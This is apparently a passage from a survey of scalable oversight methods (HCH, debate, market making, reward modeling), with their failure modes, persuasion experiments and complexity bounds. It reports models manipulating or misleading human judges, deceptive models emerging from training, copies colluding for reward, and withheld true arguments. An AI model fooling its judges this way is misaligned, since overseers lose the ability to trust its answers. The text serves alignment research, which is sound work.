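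It's hard to determine what market making converges to, partly because the procedure isn't a standard game or optimization problem. The adversary should optimize only for the current step, but its argument also changes the situation it faces in the next one. Debate has a game value that doesn't depend on the training method, but nobody has defined an equivalent for market making.

Rewarding the adversary differently would solve the one-coin problem. In the mechanism proposed by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, which generalizes market making, copies of a model take turns to offer information. Each copy earns the amount by which its information improved H's decision, minus the cost of providing it. H judges the improvement at the end, after seeing all the information. Showing the coin improves H's forecast and earns a reward, while silence earns nothing. They argue that, in equilibrium, the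 first copy gives information that no later copy would gain by challenging, and the others say nothing. The process must always allow one more copy to speak, because a fixed number of copies could collude to raise their total reward.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) deals with a similar problem in markets whose outcome depends on the evidence that traders submit. A trader who holds back evidence can change the likely outcome and profit from it. The proposed design limits how much a trader can change their own forecast of the outcome by withholding evidence, so that submitting everything is nearly the best choice. This suits a market with many small pieces of evidence better than it suits market making, where a single decisive argument ought to be able to change H's mind completely.

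### Keeping both models short-sighted

M also has an incentive to plan ahead if its training allows it. Under the logarithmic loss, a perfect prediction has a loss of zero when H's final belief is 100 percent, but about 0.69 when it is 50 percent. M could therefore do better by making early predictions that provoke the adversary into arguments that leave H certain, whether or not that certainty is justified. Hubinger notes that prediction isn't automatically myopic, because a prediction can affect what it predicts. He wants M to behave like a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody acted on its answer.

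He proposes that H, with M's help, check both models for signs of planning across steps, and that the result count toward their losses. M would need practice on questions relevant to this kind of oversight. Cross-examination can't replace this check on M, the model that people will use, because it only exposes the adversary's lies.

Hubinger thinks it should be easier to keep models myopic in market making than in debate. A debater has to plan several statements ahead, so an overseer has to work out whether its plans extend beyond the current debate. In market making, neither model should plan beyond its current step, so any planning across steps is a warning sign. *From Competition to Coordination* uses "myopic" differently: its language models trading evidence can be "myopic" in that they can't see past information, though such models could still plan ahead.

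### Settled but wrong

Even if M's prediction settles, H may end up believing something false. Hubinger's worry about debate, that false arguments may convince H more than true ones, also applies here, even after H has heard every possible reply. Cross-examination doesn't help if the argument rests on a mistake that H finds natural, because it contains no lie that anyone can expose.

An argument that fools H only temporarily is less of a problem. The commenter gave the example of an adversary that claims to have picked two of a hundred numbers at random, 20 and 30, and concludes that the total is about 2,500, when it actually picked two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that a fully trained adversary has no reason to use this trick as long as some later argument would change H's mind back. The commenter pointed out that the later argument also has to fit in the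 transcript. Hubinger suggested that the adversary could quote M's prediction about whether H should believe the earlier claim, but this again relies on H trusting M.

H may also never settle. If the adversary can always say something that changes H's answer, even when the answer is right, then no answer is stable. For example, an H who believes whatever they read last never reaches a settled belief.

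A commenter named Ofer described a more extreme case, in which the adversary's first argument manipulates H into a belief far from M's prediction and also persuades H not to read the rest, so later corrections have no effect. M would learn to predict the manipulated belief, and users would receive it as H's considered opinion. If such arguments existed for both "yes" and "no", the adversary could choose between them at random, and M's prediction would stay between the two, as in the coin example. Ofer added that debate seems to have the same problem. However, debate rewards an opponent for objecting, which can help if the judge still considers the objection.

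A true claim can also go unsaid because defending it costs too much. In another example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, H must choose between options 0 and 1, and the right choice is worth 1. H starts out preferring 0. A low-cost fact shows that 1 is better, a second low-cost fact seems to refute it, and a third, which costs 100, shows that the refutation is wrong. The best outcome is for someone to mention the first fact and for H to choose 1. But whoever mentions it will face the second fact, and nobody will spend 100 on the third to gain 1. The first fact therefore stays hidden and H chooses 0. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the harm is never greater than the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't proved it. Even that bound would allow serious harm when the defense is costly.

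### Questions that take centuries

The verdict also depends on when the procedure stops. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the adversary and M repeating their steps a fixed number of times, whereas Hubinger intended them to continue until M's predictions converge. The two rules give the same result only if H's belief settles within the fixed number of repetitions.

Another commenter on Hubinger's post asked what would happen if you put a question to an educated person in 1690, such as whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have thought about this for centuries and still haven't settled it. For example, they don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops bad ideas from spreading wildly when everyone can speak freely.

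With a fixed number of rounds, M would predict whatever this person believed after the last round. The commenter thought this belief might be close to random, depending mostly on the person's background and psychology. The limit would do less harm if the person stayed uncertain until they had heard enough, but most people find that hard.

With Hubinger's rule, training would have to leave out questions that take too long to settle, and developers would have to hope that M generalizes correctly to them. The loss can't ensure that it does. One model might predict H's belief at convergence, while another predicts H's belief after a thousand rounds. If every training question settles within a thousand rounds, the two models give the same answers in training and get the same loss. They disagree only on questions that take longer, like the one from 1690, which training leaves out.

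Hubinger called the thousand-round model a failure of inner alignment, though he agreed that the distinction was unclear. He couldn't say which model would come out of training, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows. He guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model, and that a non-deceptive model would probably pursue some odd proxy for H's belief.

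If M did try to report H's belief after some number of rounds, Hubinger expected it to avoid a sharp cutoff and thought it might instead average over stopping times, with longer ones less likely. With a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round, for example, the chance of getting past a thousand rounds would be about one in 23,000. M's answer about democracy would then be based almost entirely on what H thought early on.

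The commenter worried that people might have to make urgent decisions long before their views had settled. Examples were whether to support a proposed AI-run system of government and how to respond to a hostile superintelligence demanding most of humanity's resources. Hubinger took this risk seriously and said he would like people to avoid irreversible decisions while they were still working things out, though he acknowledged that this might not be possible.

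## When the four limits agree, and what a search for persuasive answers changes

A tree of people, an equilibrium of argument, a top-rated answer and a settled belief are different things, but all four lead to 39 for the sum of the eight numbers. The four schemes should give the same answer to a question, and the right one, if each reaches the optimum it aims at and three conditions hold:

- The question breaks into smaller questions whose answers settle it.
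- H can answer the smallest questions correctly without help.
- No false argument outlasts its rebuttals. H may believe something false for a while, but will drop it after hearing the replies, and the procedure leaves room for them.

### Eight numbers, four ways

In HCH, debate and recursive reward modeling, every total can be broken into pairs that H can add, so all three reach 39. If an agent in recursive reward modeling attaches a misleading note to a wrong total, an assistant answers the note before H gives a rating.

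For market making, Hubinger gave a proof in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. H listens to only two kinds of argument. One shows H a list with a single number, which is also its sum. The other quotes M's predictions for the two halves of a list and adds them. If M were wrong about a one-number list, the adversary could earn a reward by showing it to H, so M must be right about those. Now suppose M is right about every list shorter than the current one. The two quoted predictions are then correct and H can check the addition, so the adversary can earn a reward whenever M's total is different. M therefore has to predict 39 from the start. The proof describes an M that no adversary can exploit, but it doesn't show that training produces one, which was the difficulty with the coins.

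Each condition matters, because the answers can go wrong without it.

If the questions don't get smaller, the list can go in a circle, as 100 + 100 and 2 × 100 did. For example, M might answer that the eight numbers sum to 41 because the first seven sum to 37 and the last is 4, and that the first seven sum to 37 because all eight sum to 41 and the last is 4. The arithmetic in both steps is correct, but both totals are two too high. M could keep both wrong answers indefinitely. So could HCH, if the people asked for the sum of all eight numbers consult people asked for the sum of the first seven, and vice versa. In debate, the opponent can point out the circle, but that helps only if the honest side has a non-circular argument.

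A commenter on market making thought H could escape this problem by knowing how M learns. A half-trained M is more reliable on short lists, so H should find arguments that build up from seven numbers to eight more convincing than arguments that subtract to get from eight back to seven. Correct answers would then "creep up" from the small cases. The commenter admitted the idea is less natural outside arithmetic, where it may not be obvious which of two questions is simpler.

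Suppose instead that H thinks 7 + 4 is 12. HCH then answers 40 if its people split the list in the usual way. In debate and market making, H may have to choose between a calculation that gives 39 and one that gives 40, so the schemes may not agree.

Finally, suppose H would be convinced by a note that people who get 39 have usually dropped a one, and no reply would change H's mind. HCH still answers 39, because its people are only adding numbers and have no reason to write the note. In each of the other schemes, some model gains by writing it, so the answer becomes 40.

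### Who finds the smaller questions

HCH escapes the misleading note, but it asks more of H in another way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained how in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a December 2020 post by Abram Demski. "Factored cognition" is the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into parts that they handle separately. Shah distinguished two versions of it:

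- In the strong version, H can take any question and either answer it or work out which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies.
- In the weak version, a suitable tree of subquestions exists, and H can check each step of it, without ever accepting a wrong answer that rests on correct replies. H doesn't have to be able to find the tree.

HCH and imitative amplification need the strong version, since the people in the tree choose the subquestions. Debate needs only the weak version, plus debaters strong enough to find the tree. The honest debater can then answer directly any question H can check. Otherwise, it states the subquestions and their answers and explains what follows from them.

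Anyone who can cut a list in half can find the tree for a sum, so the two versions give the same result there. But H may be able to follow all thousand steps of a long mathematical proof without knowing how anyone thought of them. A debater can present the proof, but the person at the top of HCH doesn't know which lemma to ask for. Shah mentioned that H could get around this by searching through possible trees until one checks out. Whether that is allowed depends on how much computation H can use, and Shah didn't take the point further. This question leads directly to the main disagreement about the four limits.

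### An invented question on which they part

The following example is invented, including its numbers. Somebody asks whether a new speed camera reduced accidents on a road. The true answer is No. Four arguments bear on the question:

- **a**: Accidents halved in the year after the camera went up.
- **b**: The year before was unusually bad, so accidents would probably have fallen anyway.
- **c**: Accidents fell more on this road than on the roads nearby.
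- **d**: The nearby roads were carrying diverted traffic that year, which pushed their accidents up.

H's credence in Yes is 0.4 before any argument. It rises to 0.9 after argument a, falls to 0.2 after b, rises to 0.7 after c and falls to 0.1 after d. If H hears only b, H's credence is 0.3. When an agent offers an answer with one supporting argument, H's rating is H's credence in that answer after hearing the argument.

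| Scheme | What H hears | H's credence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH, if nobody in it thinks of a, b, c or d | Nothing | 0.4 in Yes | No |
| Debate opened by the Yes side, two speeches | a, b | 0.2 in Yes | No |
| The same debate, three speeches | a, b, c | 0.7 in Yes | Yes |
| The same debate, four speeches | a, b, c, d | 0.1 in Yes | No |
| Market making, once H has heard everything | a, b, c, d | 0.1 in Yes | No |
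| Reward for an answer plus one argument, user without help | a with Yes, or b with No | 0.9 in Yes, or 0.7 in No | Yes |
| The same reward, but the user sees b in reply to a | a and b with Yes, or b with No | 0.2 in Yes, or 0.7 in No | No |

HCH gives the right answer partly by luck. Nobody in it hears the misleading argument a, but nobody hears d either, so it ends up much less confident than market making. HCH would have answered Yes if H had started at 0.6, or if one person had thought of a and nobody had thought of b.

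Debate goes wrong only when the Yes side speaks last. A debater who can choose its side would give up on Yes in the versions with two or four speeches, where Yes loses, but in the three-speech version it can open with Yes and win. Market making does best here, though an M trained on an H who can read only three arguments could end up at 0.7.

Without help, the user prefers "Yes, because accidents halved" to the honest alternative, and an optimal agent will find that answer. If an assistant brings up b, the user prefers the honest answer instead. If another assistant then brought up c, the rating of Yes would return to 0.7, the same as the rating of No, so the outcome depends on who replies and when they stop.

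All this assumes that the chain of replies ends, and ends with a true one. Demski suspects that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing reply to any claim, even a true one, although he expects honest replies to be easier to find. Shah pointed out that nothing in the game would then let the players distinguish honesty from dishonesty, so no way of scoring the debate could make honesty the only equilibrium. Either the last speaker wins, or the first says something and the other concedes. Demski agreed that nothing separates the honest and dishonest equilibria for sufficiently smart players. If he is right about the replies, any advantage honesty has comes from what training finds first, not from the limit itself.

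### The dispute over search

The people in HCH write down what they think, and none of them looks for an argument like a. In the other three schemes, a model searches for the text that will most affect H's rating, verdict or belief, so an optimal model uses a misleading text if it works well enough. This is why Hubinger prefers HCH. The main objection is that, on hard problems, the people in HCH might have to run the same search themselves.

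*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes how this would happen. Let Y be a question and D a set of possible answers, such as every text under a hundred characters. Let s(X) be the rating an amplified model gives when asked "How good is answer X to Y?"

In the version that imitates, H starts with M's answer, draws another from D, asks for its rating and keeps whichever rates higher. H repeats this many times, and M learns to give the answer that is left. In the version that learns from reward, M proposes answers, and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its rating. Given unlimited computation and perfect copying, both versions end at

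the answer X in D for which s(X) is highest.

Shah and another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that the first procedure isn't really imitation. If the people being copied search only a little because they think a longer search is unsafe, a good imitator should do the same. William_S replied that the argument was about imitating a human who is free to do anything, including a full search, which imitation doesn't rule out by default. Developers could instruct H to do only limited searches, but this might be hard to combine with a capable system, and someone would first have to work out what "safe limited search" looks like.

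Designing a cipher shows why H might want to search. Someone in the tree has to try to break each candidate cipher. An H who isn't a code breaker can't split that job into steps, and even an expert knows only the existing methods of attack. H could still go through many possible attacks and keep the ones that other people in the tree rate as promising. The tree would then contain a search for highly rated answers, like the tree that approval training produces.

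Hubinger's reply about arbitrary programs, that banning them makes the system less capable but not less safe, holds here too. HCH may fail to design a good cipher, but it doesn't become dangerous. This is correct, but it applies to a weaker system than the one people wanted, and the other schemes could be made safer by restrictions too, for example by limiting debaters to quotations. HCH's remaining advantage is that its people search only if they decide to, whereas approval training and debate search by design.

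A search may also be safer when H runs it. A person in the tree knows what the question is about and can decide how many candidates to look at and which to avoid because they might cause a rating mistake. In training, developers choose the safeguards beforehand, and the same ones apply to every question. The opposing view is that a capable system will eventually need to search for good answers, whoever runs the search, so developers have to make the judge hard to fool anyway.

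Dai pressed that last problem, arguing that if the amplified judge has any weakness, a long enough training run will eventually try an answer that exploits it, and the high rating will make that answer more likely. William_S agreed, and thought the problem applied to both versions. The judge might be able to spend more effort on each new candidate, so that it never accepts a bad one however long the search runs. This works only if every deceptive answer can be exposed with enough effort. Alternatively, the judge could reject anything doubtful, but it would then lose many good answers. William_S thought nobody had yet shown that either approach would work.

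Dai suggested quantilization, picking at random from the best few percent of the answers a system would normally give instead of taking the single best one. Suppose M would normally produce a manipulative answer once in a million tries, and the developers choose at random from the top 1 percent. This makes any particular answer at most a hundred times more likely, so the manipulative one comes up at most once in ten thousand tries. A full search would give it every time if it had the highest rating. However, quantilization also makes very good but unusual answers rare.

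### What AI persuaders do to listeners

How much this matters depends on how far a persuader can move a human judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

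Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI systems did 4.6 points better. Debaters who came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, were still 4.1 points behind. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. In another experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

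The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote almost 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

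These conversations are closest to the row in the table where the user has no help, because nobody replied to the persuader and the listener had to spot errors alone. The results support the worry about rewarding answers that an unaided person likes. Training would probably increase that worry, because the researchers only gave existing models instructions and didn't train them on these listeners' reactions. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says it is already well documented that training on human ratings can reward models for misleading the raters.

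The experiments are much weaker evidence about debate, because nobody in these conversations was trying to expose false claims. Making thirty-seven claims might even be a disadvantage in a debate where one refuted point loses, since an opponent could attack the weakest. That depends on the judge sticking to the rule, and the listeners here, who had no such rule, seem to have found a long list of claims convincing in itself. A strict length limit also looks like a useful protection, although it restricts the honest side too.

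Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the policy experiments five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. If H's belief changes that much with time, a market-making model that predicts what H thinks at the end of a session isn't predicting a settled view. The listeners had heard only one side, so a full exchange of arguments might produce beliefs that last longer.

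HCH doesn't avoid the problem completely. People in the tree read each other's messages, and some of those messages will be persuasive and wrong, although the tree doesn't select for them. Ordinary people recruited online also moved listeners by 4.7 points without much preparation.

### Reading one limit as another

Several researchers have tried to connect the limits, so that a reason to trust one would also be a reason to trust another. The simplest attempt treats an HCH tree as the argument tree of a debate. Each person's answer becomes a claim, and the replies from the people they consulted become the reasons for it. For the sum, the debate follows one path through the tree of seven people. An honest debater who can see the whole tree can defend any part of it, so someone who trusts HCH has a reason to trust the debater's answer.

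Demski, who spelled out this connection in the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, thought clever debaters might break it by arguing from a tree that HCH could not have produced, such as a circular argument or an endless chain of reasons. The rule that penalizes debaters for continuing partly answers this. According to a reply in the discussion, an answer supported only by an endless tree should lose to an answer with a finite tree and draw with an answer that has no support. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find, would remain a problem. Even without them, the connection works in only one direction, because debaters may win with a tree that H could check but never find.

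*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* looks for a reason to trust debate that doesn't depend on HCH, a standard Demski was unsure about. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that whenever an outcome would be terrible by human standards, somebody could explain to a human why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. If H had a reliable source of defeaters, H could judge proposals without approving a disaster. A model trained to produce defeaters would also produce convincing fake ones, so Demski adds the assumption that every fake defeater has a defeater too.

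His scoring rule awards one point for a decisive-looking objection and deducts two for a defeated statement. In the camera example, Yes opens with a. No replies with b, so No gains one point and Yes loses two. Yes replies with c, so Yes gains one and No loses two. No replies with d, so No gains one and Yes loses two again. Yes ends on −3 and No on 0. If Yes had conceded after b, it would have ended on −2, so a debater who expects d does better to concede.

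Shah found a weakness in this rule. A debater who answers a lie gains one point, but then loses two if the liar replies convincingly. If that happens with probability p, the expected gain is 1 − 2p, which is positive only when p is below one half. Otherwise the debater does best to concede and leave the lie unanswered. In the example, if No expects Yes to find c and doubts it could find d itself, No says nothing and H stays at 0.9. Demski accepted that this was a serious problem and a high bar to meet. He also conceded that his argument for dropping zero-sum scoring needed some odd assumptions, under which debate looked fairly hopeless anyway.

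Shah tried to show that the assumption about defeaters brings HCH-like trees back. H can check an answer by asking for the best objection to it, then the best objection to that, and so on until there are no more objections. Demski replied that removing manipulative arguments doesn't show that every question with a correct answer has such a tree, and Shah conceded this.

The construction is still useful for comparing the limits. If people in HCH asked these questions about the camera and got good replies, they would hear a, b, c and d and end at 0.1, the same as market making. But asking for the best objection means asking for the most convincing text somebody can find. HCH can match the other limits on this question if its people search for persuasive arguments, but then, like them, it needs assurance that the true arguments win.

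### Choosing the limit with a weight

Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, also from 2020, combines the two schemes in one training run. The debaters are copies of Amp(M), meaning that a human consulting M writes each argument. After each argument, Amp(M) decides whether the question has a good enough answer to end the debate. When the debate ends, Amp(M) judges which side's arguments were more helpful. M then learns from both the result of the debate and the difference between its own answers and those of Amp(M). A further penalty discourages behavior that Amp(M) considers potentially catastrophic.

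In its simplest form, the combined loss is

L = w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (debate loss),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. If the developers move w toward 1 as training goes on, the limit is HCH. If they move it toward 0, the limit is the debate equilibrium. They can also get HCH by always stopping after the first argument, because then there is no debate to win. Hubinger wanted the procedure to end at HCH, with debate as a help along the way. Debate can reward arguments that the people supplying the examples wouldn't have thought of, and it gives the models a reason to look for deception in each other.

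Shah doubted that the debate half would still have the equilibrium people hope for, since each player now includes a human, and humans don't play to win. In his rock-paper-scissors example, M advises a human who dislikes paper and plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. For the human to play each move equally often, M has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time.

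The imitation loss pulls M away from that advice by training it to copy what the human actually does, and the human plays paper only a third of the time. M then recommends paper less often, so the human plays it still less often, and after many rounds M never recommends paper. An opponent can easily beat a player who never plays paper. Hubinger wasn't very worried, because he mostly wanted to end at HCH. He also expected that in most cases M and Amp(M) would become so similar that the debate equilibrium would be recoverable.

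Setting w to 1 also doesn't select a single answer when imitative amplification has several fixed points. The debate phase would then influence which one M reaches, so persuasive habits M learned in debate could affect its final answers even after the weight on debate had fallen to zero.

Hubinger also describes letting the model pursue the reward as long as its answers stay within a fixed distance of HCH's. Whether this is safe depends on how developers measure distance. "The camera worked" and "The camera never worked" differ by one word, so a measure that counts differing words would treat them as nearly the same.

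## How hard a problem each limit can solve

All four schemes can add eight numbers, but that task is too easy to show how far beyond H each limit reaches. Researchers measure this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. Irving and colleagues applied it to debate in 2018. Hubinger applied it to all four schemes in two posts in July 2020, beginning with *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*.

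### Six classes of problem

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems. If n is the length of the input, a quantity grows polynomially when it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponentially when it grows like 2ⁿ. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10^30. The classes that matter here, from smallest to largest, are:

- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a list of numbers adds up to a given total.
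- NP: problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as whether a map has a round trip that visits each city exactly once.
- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP: problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.
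- R: problems that some algorithm always answers correctly after a finite time, with no limit on how long.

Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP and that EXP is smaller than R. Most believe P is also smaller than NP and PSPACE, but nobody has proved either.

### Putting an algorithm in H's place

Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H and gave the models unlimited computing power, so only the quality of the supervision limits what a model can do. If developers train a model M to copy H's answers, M can solve only the problems H can, which are those in P. If M instead proposes an answer with a proof and H checks it, M can solve problems in NP, because H can check proofs it may be unable to find. Letting an opponent object to the proof raises the limit one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy,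 and allowing a reply raises it another level. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

Hubinger turned this into a definition that covers any training scheme. A scheme accesses a class C if, for every problem L in C, H has some polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model M satisfies

M(x) = "yes" exactly when the right answer to x is yes, for every instance x of L.

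H may consult the models during training, and each consultation counts as a single step for H, however much work the model does.

The definition only requires that M's answer be right if M is optimal, so H doesn't have to be able to tell whether it is right. Somebody who knew that M was optimal could trust the answer without checking it. If people could rely only on answers that H can check directly, debate could not solve problems outside NP.

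The definition only requires that some strategy exists, and somebody still has to find it. A problem can be in a class even if nobody knows a method for solving it. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in P, since a program with the proof already written into it finishes in constant time.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Any problem in PSPACE translates, in polynomial time, into the question of whether a certain kind of formula is true. Here is a small one, in which every variable is 0 or 1:

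∃x ∀y ∃z: x = 1 and y ≠ z.

The formula ∃x ∀y ∃z (x = 1 and y ≠ z), where each variable is 0 or 1, means that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes the part in parentheses true. Suppose Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob claims that it is false. They set the variables in the order they appear, with Alice choosing those marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob choosing those marked ∀ ("for every"). Alice sets x to 1, Bob picks a value for y, and Alice picks the opposite value for z. The judge checks that x is 1 and that y and z differ, so Alice wins whichever value Bob picks.

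If the order were ∃x ∃z ∀y, Bob would choose last and could win by setting y equal to z, so that formula is false. In general, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, so an optimal debater gives the right answer when asked whether it is true. A hundred variables can be filled in about 10^30 ways, and the judge has to check only the one the debaters chose.

Plain debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE when the judge is a fixed polynomial-time algorithm. A computer can work out who wins by trying every possible continuation in turn, storing only the line it is currently following. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory.

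Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting the primes up to some large number, where H could never check the answer directly. There are 172 primes up to 1,024 and 97 up to 512, which leaves 75 in the upper half. Alice states the first two figures, and the judge gets the third by subtraction. If her total is false, the debate then goes as it did for the sum, and after ten splits a single number is left for the judge to test. For numbers of up to a hundred digits, the debate takes about 330 splits, so the judge does a few hundred subtractions and tests one number. The best method that Irving and colleagues knew of would need something like 10^50 steps.

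### Why the tree reaches EXP

Irving and colleagues expected amplification to match debate, because PSPACE is also the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve. But HCH has no depth limit, and a deeper tree can solve harder problems.

The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. At every step, the machine reads the symbol in that cell, writes a symbol there, and moves the head left or right. A fixed rule determines what it writes and which way it moves, based on the symbol it read and which of a few internal states it is in.

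Suppose H must say what cell 2 holds at time 2 and whether the head is there. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells 1, 2 and 3 at time 1. H asks three people about those cells. They reply that cell 1 holds a 1, cell 2 holds a 0 with the head on it, and cell 3 holds a 1. If the rule is that a head reading 0 writes a 1 and moves right, then at time 2 cell 2 holds a 1 and the head has moved to cell 3. Each of the three people could answer in the same way by asking about time 0, when the tape holds the original input and H can read it directly.

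By induction, every person in the tree answers correctly. Those asked about time 0 are right because they read the input. If everyone asked about time t − 1 is right, then everyone asked about time t is right, because they only have to apply the rule to those answers. The time falls at every level, so the questions always reach time 0 and M = Amp(M) has only one solution.

One can design the machine so that it ends with its head on cell 1 and stays there. To decide whether it accepts an input, the person at the top works out a time T by which it must have finished and asks about the state of cell 1 at that time. T may be exponentially large, but it has only polynomially many digits, just as a million has only seven, so every message is short enough for H to read. After ten steps the bottom row of the tree already has 59,049 people, but many of them answer the same question, and M has to learn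 only one answer to each.

Limiting message length also makes EXP a natural upper bound. If messages can be at most polynomially long, there are only exponentially many possible questions. A computer could list them all and fill in the answers in exponential time, starting with those H can answer alone.

Pointers remove that barrier. Each person in the tree receives the machine's state and pointers to the parts of the tape on either side of the head. They carry out one step, which changes only the symbols near the head, and ask the next person to continue. Nobody reads the whole tape, so it can be any length, and the tree can simulate any machine that eventually halts. Amplification with pointers can therefore solve every problem in R. If the machine never halts, the chain of questions never ends, and "yes" and "no" both satisfy M = Amp(M).

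Irving, the debate paper's first author, thinks pointers are a simple idea but calls the results that depend on them having unlimited memory silly, because no real computer has unlimited memory. A reader asked him whether a dishonest debater could use pointers to keep the judge busy forever. Irving replied that the debaters may have to do unlimited work in preparation, but the judge's work stays polynomial. He added that a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do much more work than it would need to do against an honest opponent.

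### The bounds and their corrections

Hubinger's second post, published on July 22, 2020, corrected his first, published on July 16. All the entries are lower bounds, so a scheme might also solve problems outside the class listed for it.

| Scheme | Before July 2020 | July 16 | July 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying H without help | P | P | P |
| Recursive reward modeling | NP | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | – | PSPACE | EXP |
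| Imitative amplification, weak HCH | – | PSPACE | EXP |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP | NEXP |
| Market making | – | EXP | EXP |
| Market making with pointers | – | R | R |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | – | R | R |

In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each person ran one step of the machine and passed the entire tape to the next person. The tape had to fit in a message, which limited the proof to PSPACE. A commenter then sketched the argument about single cells. Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification and said he was already preparing a similar proof, based on his proof for market making.

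The bound for recursive reward modeling also rose. Leike and colleagues had compared the user to someone checking a proposed solution, which gives NP. Hubinger instead had H use the closeness rule, which turns both approval-based amplification and single-step reward modeling into imitative amplification, so every bound for weak HCH also applies to them.

Cross-examination lets debate solve problems in NEXP by committing a dishonest debater to an answer too large to write down. Suppose Alice claims to have an exponentially large timetable with no clashes. In plain debate, she could invent each entry when Bob asks for it, making it fit her earlier answers. In cross-examination, Bob can ask two copies of Alice about different entries, and neither copy knows what the other answered. Alice can be sure their answers are consistent only if every copy describes the same timetable.

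The protocols that spare the honest debater exponential work don't yet have some features of other debate protocols. Prover-estimator debate, for example, has no counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether a new protocol could restore counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, while still avoiding obfuscated arguments.

### Market making if H can't trust M

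The proof for market making has the same form as Hubinger's proof for sums, but it uses a Turing machine's tape at earlier times instead of shorter lists. The adversary quotes M's predictions about an earlier time and states what follows from them under the machine's rule. H checks that the rule was applied correctly but accepts the predictions. One argument per question is enough, and at equilibrium the adversary gets no reward.

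The commenter on *AI safety via market making* who raised the problem of long sums estimated that the scheme corresponds to NP if H can't rely on M's other answers. H then has to check every argument, so the adversary must fit a complete proof into a transcript of polynomial length, and NP is the class of problems with such proofs. Debate reaches PSPACE with a transcript of the same length.

Hubinger answered the point about sums by letting the adversary quote M, then realized that the same method reaches R. He found this exciting because the best result for debate was NEXP. Another commenter replied that debate could probably reach R as well if the judge were allowed to assume that the debaters answer all smaller questions correctly. If so, the gap between the two schemes in the table comes partly from what each proof allows H to assume.

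### A judge nobody can look inside

A human judge also differs from a polynomial-time algorithm in that nobody can read a person's code. In *The need to relativise in debate* (June 2025), Irving argued that a proof about oversight should "relativize", meaning that it should still hold when everyone can consult an oracle, such as the one that stands for human judgment in doubly-efficient debate. This requirement affects how many debaters the scheme needs.

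Without an oracle, one debater is enough for PSPACE, because the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true statement in that class. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, so "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, x = 5 and y = 7 give 35 for "and" and −23 for "or". The checker tests the prover's claims at random numbers like these, and a false claim almost always fails.

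The method breaks down if one step in the argument depends on a person's opinion, such as whether a sentence is misleading. A computer can store a sentence as zeros and ones, but the method also requires the checker to evaluate that step with other digits, such as 5. No sentence corresponds to those digits, so the checker has nothing to ask the person. For an oracle chosen at random, a single prover falls short of PSPACE with probability one.

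The proof for debate avoids this problem because the judge evaluates the formula only once, on actual zeros and ones, and can consult a person while doing so. Including human judgment therefore requires a second debater. Similarly, two provers who can't communicate are enough for NEXP without an oracle, but with an oracle the proof needs two opposing debaters who can question copies of each other.

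Irving offers this as a rule of thumb, and only as a necessary condition. A shared oracle can represent human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of a model's own intuition, which make obfuscated arguments possible.

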